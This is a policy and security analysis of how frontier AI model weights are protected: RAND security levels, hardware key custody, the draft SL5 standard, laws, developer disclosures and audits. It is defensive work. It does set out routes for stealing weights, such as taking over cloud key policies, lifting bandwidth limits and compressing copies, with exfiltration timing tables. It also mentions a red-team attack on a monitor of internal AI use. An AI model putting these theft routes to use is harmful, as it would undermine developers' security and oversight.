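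SL4 extends the limit to every connection and enforces it in hardware. RAND suggests that no more than about 5% of the weights' size should leave a protected site or machine in a year. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or 3.2 kilobytes a second. A single busy serving machine sends about 40 kilobytes of answers a second, more than 12 times the limit even if no other machine used any of the allowance.

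RAND says the threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would severely disrupt legitimate work. The second concern is reasonable for a busy public service. A developer could set the limit at normal traffic instead, but 500 machines already send out answers totaling most of the model's size every day. Strict limits are much more practical for a model that only a few people use.

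#### Weights inside an HSM

At SL5, a developer can keep the weights on a completely isolated network that lets out no more than 50 gigabytes of data a month. At that rate, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take 40 months, or four months if an attacker needed only a tenth of the data.

For models in use, RAND proposes a new kind of HSM that would store the weights, run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but have no function for outputting the weights. This would remove the main weakness of envelope encryption, because no machine outside the device would need the decrypted weights. RAND also specifies an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", although FIPS 140-3 has only four levels.

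SL5 also forbids any alternative way to recover a lost key. A developer following this rule would give up the recovery features that cloud providers build in, and would need several separately protected copies of the model.

#### What key custody depends on

RAND warns that strength in one area does not compensate for a gap in another. An attacker who finds a single forgotten copy of the unencrypted weights does not need the key. The report therefore requires two independent layers of defense for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. An HSM and the KMS policy in front of it would not count as two layers against key misuse, because an intruder who rewrites the policy can have the HSM unwrap the data key.

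### The 2026 SL5 standard

RAND's idea of an HSM for weights still has support. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance among AI security priorities, and confidential computing fourth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective priorities. Several of the paper's authors work for RAND or for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers.

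The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would instead build many of an HSM's protections into the AI chips. It sets out what a developer must start preparing now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the standard, updated it on June 4, 2026, but it is still version 0.1. The group consulted security staff from leading AI developers, who do not necessarily endorse the result.

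The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security requirements, or controls. An overlay keeps the original controls and fills in or tightens their details. For example, one NIST control requires protected storage for cryptographic keys but lets each organization choose the safeguards. The overlay requires a hardware-protected key store. The standard covers 43 controls in ten families, chosen because they take years to put in place. The rest of SL5 is to come from existing government standards and later versions of the overlay.

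#### Isolated enclaves

All SL5 work takes place on a network with no outside connections. The weights are kept on this network in "Weight Enclaves", each confined to one building. Only tested and signed software may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Hardware restricts how much data can leave each enclave, although the standard does not yet specify the limit. To stay within it, a developer could remove the model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out. Data too large for the connection must be moved on encrypted physical media.

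The isolated network would put the weights out of reach of an intruder in a public cloud's control plane, but it would still have its own administrators. The standard therefore requires two people to authorize sensitive operations on the weights or their keys, and one of them must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. It suggests enforcing this by splitting a secret between them, which is stronger than a policy rule that an administrator can edit.

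The isolation also makes the standard unsuitable for a public chatbot. It is mainly meant for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and would earn more by using its best model internally than by serving it to customers.

#### Chips that do not trust their host

In an ordinary server, the main processor controls the accelerators, so an intruder who controls the processor may be able to read what they hold. The standard requires each accelerator in an enclave to protect itself through several features:

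- **A root of trust**, the component on which the chip's other security checks depend, with an identity key installed during manufacture.
- **Its own key storage**, which the host computer cannot read.
- **Memory isolation** that the accelerator controls and the host cannot override.
- **Attestation and signed code**, so that the chip can prove what it is running and reject unapproved programs.
- **Encrypted links** to other accelerators.

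The accelerator would receive encrypted data, block the host from its memory, then decrypt the data and do its calculations. It would encrypt the results before restoring the host's access. Unlike ordinary envelope encryption, this would keep data keys and readable weights off the host, where a thief could find them. The accelerator still has to hold readable data while it calculates, so the standard also requires protection against physical tampering.

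#### Gaps in current chips

Thiergart and colleagues find that current accelerators fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the main processor, so a weakness in that processor can undermine the GPU's protection, as TEE.fail showed. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which leaves another gap because an SL5 attacker may well attempt them.

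Current chips also cannot prevent someone from combining individually permitted operations to leak data. Clulow found the same kind of problem in HSM commands in 2003. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the developer could merge operations into larger units and verify that these cannot leak data, even in combination. This does not need the chip maker's help but may make the software more complicated.

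Security features must be designed into a chip before it is manufactured, so a developer cannot add them later. The standard lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. If no manufacturer makes them, a developer could finish the building and train its staff by 2028 and still not meet the standard.

### What official guidance and law require

Official guidance is much less demanding. In April 2024, the NSA, CISA and partner agencies from other countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advises organizations to encrypt weights and keep the keys in an HSM. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists that document as a reference. Keeping keys in an HSM is sound protection against key extraction, but a developer could follow the advice exactly and still have fifteen accounts that can use the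 key or grant themselves access to it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is more detailed. Developers can sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For unreleased weights, its safety and security chapter calls for 256-bit encryption with keys stored on a TPM, and for confidential computing with attested TEEs where appropriate. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. This flexibility is useful because a TPM is designed to protect keys on one machine, while a large developer has to manage access for hundreds of machines.

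California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not mention hardware or keys. A developer with weak key custody could therefore comply by describing its practices accurately and following them. Theft of weights is a reportable incident in itself only if it results in death or injury. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published a template for such frameworks based on the EU code and SB 53, but said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

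Illinois has since gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026 and effective January 1, 2027. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the act requires covered developers to adopt safeguards against theft of, tampering with and unauthorized access to weights. Developers must therefore protect the weights rather than merely describe their protection, but the act specifies what the safeguards must prevent, not how developers should keep their keys.

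*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July, compares AI data centers with older supercomputing centers. Its list of threats includes compromised firmware and vulnerable accelerators, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. NIST is also writing its own SP 800-53 overlays for AI, and has renamed the project "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems". The overlays could eventually give the SL5 standard's ideas official status, or compete with them.

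### Whether the attacker classes still hold

RAND's classes are based on the assumption that skill is scarce and expensive, which AI could weaken. RAND warned that its scores described feasibility in 2024 and that new tools could make existing attacks more accessible.

Gekker and colleagues warn that AI can help attackers find software flaws and carry out attacks on a larger scale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, also expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. Nevo adds that defenders may adopt AI more slowly because they have to test and approve changes to important systems.

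The change would matter most for attack methods that only states could use in 2024. RAND's experts rated eight of the 38 methods as probably infeasible for the three lowest attacker classes but feasible for at least one of the two highest. If AI let criminals use one of those eight, RAND's rule for assigning defenses would move the defense against it down to SL3.

AI helps more with some kinds of attack than with others. A model can help an attacker search for software flaws, but it cannot attach an interposer to a server or intercept a shipment of chips. A small criminal group might therefore gain some of a state's ability to attack networks without gaining its ability to carry out physical attacks, and such a group would not fit on RAND's single scale. The levels would still be useful as lists of defenses, but they would be a less reliable guide to which attackers those defenses can stop.

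Developers aiming at SL3 have a reason to adopt SL4's network defenses early. RAND requires only two independent layers of defense at SL3 because it assumes that criminals have only occasional access to unknown software flaws. If AI models can find such flaws routinely, that assumption fails. Cloud control planes are particularly exposed because intruders can reach their software over a network. Intruders may find it easier to make an HSM use a key, even if extracting the key from a well-made HSM remains difficult.

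A theft could also make later thefts easier. Someone who stole the weights of a model good at finding software flaws could use the model against other targets without its developer's restrictions or monitoring.

### The cost of SL5 and the case for an option

Many people would object that no working AI company can operate at SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching the level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic would also be starting from a low level, reportedly at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

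The effect on research could be as serious as the expense. Researchers could not experiment freely in an enclave, wireless devices would be banned, and nobody could enter a protected area alone. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several sites may become infeasible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that the monitoring methods ordinary companies use may not handle the volume of data in AI systems, and that every hour spent containing an incident wastes expensive computing time. A company that accepted these burdens could fall behind rivals that did not.

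Proponents reply that developers don't have to work this way yet. They want SL5 to be an option that a developer could activate within about six months, so the standard concentrates on buildings, chips and staff. Research could continue at its present speed until a model became dangerous or strategically important enough to justify the restrictions. Nevo proposes that the US government fund and own the largest facilities, because companies bear only part of the harm from a theft. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) likewise argue that protecting AI companies is a national security responsibility.

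The SL5 team is already building prototypes of mock data centers with leading developers, according to MATS, a research training program. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research.

The reply is persuasive about lost productivity, because preparing a secure facility does not force anyone to work in it. It is weaker on cost, because somebody has to pay for the buildings and chips even if no developer uses them. Waiting also carries a risk specific to weights. If the 2-terabyte model spends a year at SL3 and a state steals a copy before the developer recognizes how dangerous the model is, moving it into an enclave will not recover that copy. To avoid this, the developer would have to decide which models will need SL5 before training them, when it knows least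 about what they will be able to do.

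## What frontier developers disclose about protecting weights

The leading AI developers publish much more about who can reach their weights than about the keys that encrypt them. Anthropic gives the most detail and has named ten main controls, but it does not say in that list where it keeps its keys. Google DeepMind's safety framework does not discuss keys, and OpenAI's most specific statements date from 2024. An outsider cannot tell from these documents whether any of the three protects its weights with HSMs, or how many of its administrators could change the rules for using a key.

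### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to models that might help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It activated them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures, which are meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

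Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls and highlighted four. First, employees who need access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Second, employees' computers run only approved software. Third, changes to code repositories that contain weights or security systems need a cryptographic signature and sometimes extra reviews, and Claude helps review routine changes. Fourth, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

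In its disclosure, Anthropic mentions encryption only as an item in a list of network security measures. It does not say what it encrypts, which keys it uses or who can change the policies for those keys. The controls it chose not to describe may cover these points. Anthropic knows the options, since it helped write the design for releasing keys only to attested machines.

#### The attackers that ASL-3 excludes

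Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect model weights from hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, some insiders, and state campaigns that don't specifically target the company. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

ASL-3 is also not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition requires no special skill, and it covers the employees who are best placed to steal a model. In the 2-terabyte example, all twelve people who can edit the key's policy would probably qualify.

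A criminal who took over one of those twelve accounts would still be in scope. But the KMS would receive the same requests from the criminal as from a dishonest employee, so a control that cannot stop the employee may not stop the criminal either. Anthropic's approval rule helps against both if nobody can use a key or edit its policy without approval.

Anthropic excludes capable states because it expects the model would add little to the harm they can already do. This is reasonable for advice on making weapons, since such states have their own experts. It is less reasonable for a model that is valuable for hacking or AI research, because a state might want such a model for itself.

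#### Changes since May 2025

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped tying ASL-3 to a fixed list of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid", but kept the goal. Its risk report from that month names ten notable controls: limits on outgoing data, approval by a second person, a ban on unapproved software, hardware security keys, approved devices, restrictions on where staff can store weights in the cloud, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, separation of networks, central monitoring, and rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Several had appeared in the 2025 report in more general terms.

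The last control addresses the kind of theft Capital One suffered, because Paige Thompson used the bank's credentials from outside its network. Hourly logins would shorten the life of a stolen session like the one hackers took from a Safe developer before the Bybit theft. They would not stop an attacker from stealing a data key, because one request to a KMS takes much less than an hour. Anthropic enforces the storage restrictions through the cloud's own policies, so their strength depends on who can edit those policies.

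Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists the same ten controls as its February report but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document on ai.rud.is. The February list marked a redaction on only one control, the approval rule. Given these caveats, readers cannot rely on the ten descriptions as written. The increase does not show that security got worse, because Anthropic may have examined its controls more closely.

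The August report still excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Anthropic acknowledges it cannot currently stop such states and says no other frontier developer can. It expects this to get harder as it adds computers at providers whose security varies. Stricter checks on customers and better defenses against copying a model through its answers will also make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

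#### Anthropic's plans

Anthropic keeps a public roadmap of its security goals, last updated on October 19, 2026. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, but has not published the list. It recently added goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of the machines, because it is building more of its own facilities.

The roadmap also shows that Anthropic changed its mind about isolated networks. In May 2026, it doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less effort into the physical protections that such sites would need.

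A second project, inference verification, checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic has a prototype running on its production systems. The check would help detect an intruder who had altered a model, but not one who had copied it.

Confidential computing has received less attention. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, shows that in February 2026 the company considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development. It also considered a trial in which even researchers would use models only through an interface, without direct access to the weights. Anthropic chose neither for its first two projects. It may already serve some models inside TEEs, but the proposed study suggests that it was not yet using confidential computing throughout development.

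### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) ties security to what a model can do. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could greatly increase the harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures "may include" a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks, realistic attack exercises and a 24-hour response team.

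Google DeepMind's framework adopts RAND's security goals but not its lists of concrete measures, so the reference to RAND commits the company to less than it seems to. Following RAND's SL2 list would mean keeping every key in a KMS, but a developer could follow Google DeepMind's framework without doing so. Google may well do this anyway, since it sells a KMS, and it says its security often exceeds the recommended levels.

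Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI development and SL4 for one that can do the work of any of its AI research teams. SL3 measures may include preventing anyone from getting access alone, and SL4 measures may include isolating the weights. However, the company can accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. This makes sense when a thief could get an equally capable model elsewhere, but if every developer reasoned this way, none would have to be the first to strengthen its security.

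Google DeepMind concedes in its Frontier Safety Framework that states might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks. It still recommends only Level 2+ security, arguing that defenders can use AI too and that stronger security would slow innovation. That argument depends on defenders adapting before the thief does much damage. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new level but finds that the framework relies on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

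### OpenAI's statements since 2024

In May 2024, OpenAI called for research into extending trusted hardware from ordinary processors to AI chips, so that only authorized GPUs could decrypt a model's weights. NVIDIA's newer GPUs now provide part of what OpenAI asked for, but the proposal did not describe OpenAI's own systems, so it is not evidence that OpenAI uses the GPUs this way.

The following month, OpenAI described its research systems, which ran in Azure and kept credentials and other secrets in a KMS. Several people had to approve access to stored weights, and outgoing traffic could reach only approved destinations. OpenAI used Entra ID to identify its staff, and may still have been using it in July 2025, when Dirk-jan Mollema reported the flaw that Microsoft then repaired.

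OpenAI's later statements are more general. In December 2025, it listed access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring among its defenses. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its safety and security practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The framework supplements the older Preparedness Framework, which covers the most serious risks and can go beyond what the law requires.

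### In place, planned or not stated

| Subject | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Mentioned without details | Not discussed in its framework | Proposed in 2024 for weights on GPUs |
| Where keys are kept | Not stated | Not discussed in its framework | In 2024, a KMS for credentials and secrets |
| Confidential computing | Considered for study in 2026, not chosen | Not discussed in its framework | Proposed in 2024 |
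| Approval by a second person | In place | Possible measure at SL3 | In place in 2024 |
| Limits on outgoing data | In place, speed not stated | Possible measure at SL3 | In place, speed not stated |
| Cloud used | AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, besides its own service | Google's own infrastructure | Azure in 2024 |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* gives a rough idea of common practice. The Forum, an industry group whose members include all three developers, consulted its members' security staff. The brief recommends encrypting stored weights with a strong method such as AES-256 and using encrypted connections to move them. It also recommends that critical tasks require two or more administrators to cooperate, and that companies consider independent audits. It does not specify where to keep the encryption keys, and the Forum cautions that its advice may not suit every company.

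#### Weights in other companies' clouds

Anthropic offers Claude directly and through AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, so its security also depends on those providers. It requires them to have controls equivalent to its own, including access approval, protection against insiders, audit logs and regular attack tests.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than the computers that hold them. According to the essay, Anthropic's promise to protect against corporate spies should cover spies working for a company that hosts its models, and Anthropic probably could not stop them. An Anthropic employee replied that, in their view, the company was well protected even against people at its partners who could physically reach the machines, but said they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked those partners.

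The essay is right about ordinary cloud machines, whose memory the provider can read. Attested trusted execution environments would weaken the essay's argument, but the attacks of 2025 showed that someone with physical access can defeat some of them. The reply is an informed impression, not evidence. To settle the dispute, Anthropic or its partners would have to disclose how the machines serving Claude protect weights from the provider's own staff, which the list of equivalent controls does not explain.

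### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data protects weights without relying on a key. A thief who has the data key, or has found an unencrypted copy, still has to move a very large file. The limit applies equally to an intruder and an administrator with every permission.

Copying the 2-terabyte model takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights or choosing a smaller model.

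| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 16 bits per weight | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Whole model, 4 bits per weight | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| A tenth of the original data | 200 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |
| A model with 30 billion parameters, 16 bits per weight | 60 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 13 hours |

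Storing each weight in 4 bits usually makes a model somewhat worse, but a thief might accept that. To compress the weights, the thief needs a readable copy and computing power inside the developer's systems. Encrypted data looks random and barely compresses, so a thief who can reach only the encrypted file must take all 2 terabytes. Encryption and a data limit therefore strengthen each other.

The limit on outgoing data has to cover the whole site, because an intruder who controlled all 500 serving machines could copy the model in 53 minutes if each machine could send 10 megabits per second. The limit also has to be low enough for someone to notice the theft before it ends. Capital One took 117 days to learn of its breach. To make a 200-gigabyte copy take that long, a developer would have to limit the thief to about 158 kilobits per second, half of what one busy serving machine sends in ordinary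 answers.

In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on how fast data can leave its network "preliminary". It expected them to become low enough over time that stealing weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an intruder who had compromised much of the network. Setting up the limits had already forced the company to find out where its data was going, which helped it detect unusual traffic. Anthropic has not published the speeds it allows, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the limits would delay a theft.

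#### Exceptions and changes to the limit

Any developer that serves its models through several clouds must sometimes send a whole model to a provider. At the limit of 10 megabits per second, sending the 2-terabyte model would take more than two weeks, so the developer probably needs a faster route. A thief who gained control of that route could avoid the limit. In 2025, Anthropic said it was still reducing the exceptions to its controls, but it did not describe those exceptions.

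Raising the limit from 10 megabits to 1 gigabit per second would cut the time needed to steal the weights from 18.5 days to about 4.4 hours. In a cloud, the same control plane may manage both the network settings and the key policies. An intruder who took over an account that administered both could grant themselves access to the data key and then lift the limit. Copying the file to another customer's storage inside the same cloud might not be subject to the developer's network limit, so restrictions on storage locations also matter.

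A network limit built into separate hardware, as RAND asks for at SL4, would still work after such a takeover. A developer could also require two people to approve any increase in the limit and send an alarm to staff who do not administer the cloud. A network limit does not stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the developer still needs guards and controls on storage media.

### Outside estimates of security levels

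In *Security*, a talk on May 30, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. A few might have begun some SL4 work, while others were far behind. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force and works with the industry, said that no developer had stated its level publicly. The estimate is Thiergart's informed judgment, not an audit finding.

Thiergart also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this practice to decline. Encryption in the data center would not protect an unencrypted copy on a laptop. Anthropic's restrictions on devices and storage locations are aimed at similar risks.

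Confidential reviews that reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in 2026 support the same conclusion. The two estimates are a year apart and may draw on some of the same contacts, so their agreement is only modest evidence. Anthropic's ASL-3 is not equivalent to RAND's SL3, because RAND designed SL3 to resist insiders, while ASL-3 does not cover attacks by the insiders with the most access.

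### Incidents involving weights

The confirmed leaks of weights involved people who had received them legitimately. In 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. Neither leak required an attack on a key, because the recipients already had usable copies.

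Nobody appears to have confirmed a theft of weights from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents, but these were about chip design, not weights.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. Because the model was still on its own machines, Anthropic could end the access, and it did so within 90 minutes of learning about it.

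The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. A careful thief would not announce a theft, and the developer might not notice it. California's law also does not require developers to report every theft. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended treating any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Under such a rule, an absence of reports would be stronger evidence that no thefts had occurred, though developers could still miss some.

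### Why developers disclose little

Anthropic says it redacts its security roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defenses. The second is a strong reason to redact known weaknesses. If one system does not yet require a second person's approval, publishing that fact would show a thief which system to target.

Security is a much weaker reason for keeping the basic design secret. Cryptographers have long held that a system should remain secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Microsoft followed this principle when it published the firmware of its Azure HSM chip. A thief would gain little from learning that a developer keeps its keys in an HSM and that two separate teams control the policy. Developers may also stay silent because a precise statement is easier to prove wrong, or because the truth would be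 embarrassing.

Anthropic redacts the public version of its roadmap but gives the unredacted version to all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. A determined state, the kind of attacker Anthropic fears most, could try to recruit any of those employees, and so may know more about the plans than the public does.

### What an outsider could verify

Reviewers can examine secret material without publishing it. In 2025, Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR the redacted passages of a pilot risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* drew on confidential material about Anthropic's February 2026 report and still concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request such reviews and approve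 the reviewers. These reviews are a useful precedent, but METR was judging the risk that AI might automate research, not how well Anthropic protects its weights.

A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI, according to ai.rud.is. The employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed some of them. Auditors could test weight protections in a similar way and publish only the results.

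One test could use a worthless model the same size as a real one, encrypted and stored in the same way. Auditors would receive an ordinary cloud administrator's account and try to get the data key. Publishing whether the key was released would answer the main question about key custody without describing the defenses. The auditors could then try to send the dummy weights out of the network and report how much left before someone stopped them.

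A developer could also let auditors confirm how many accounts can use the key, how many more can change its policy, and how many people must approve a higher limit on outgoing data. For the 2-terabyte model, the first two numbers would be three and twelve, which would show a serious weakness without naming any account holder.

Audit results go out of date quickly, because one changed setting can undo a control. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its human feedback contractors' traffic without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records of what they would have caught, so the gap didn't show up there. An audit just before the change would have found that the filters worked, and that finding would have been wrong for the next eleven months. Unannounced tests repeated through the year would have been much more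 likely to catch the gap.
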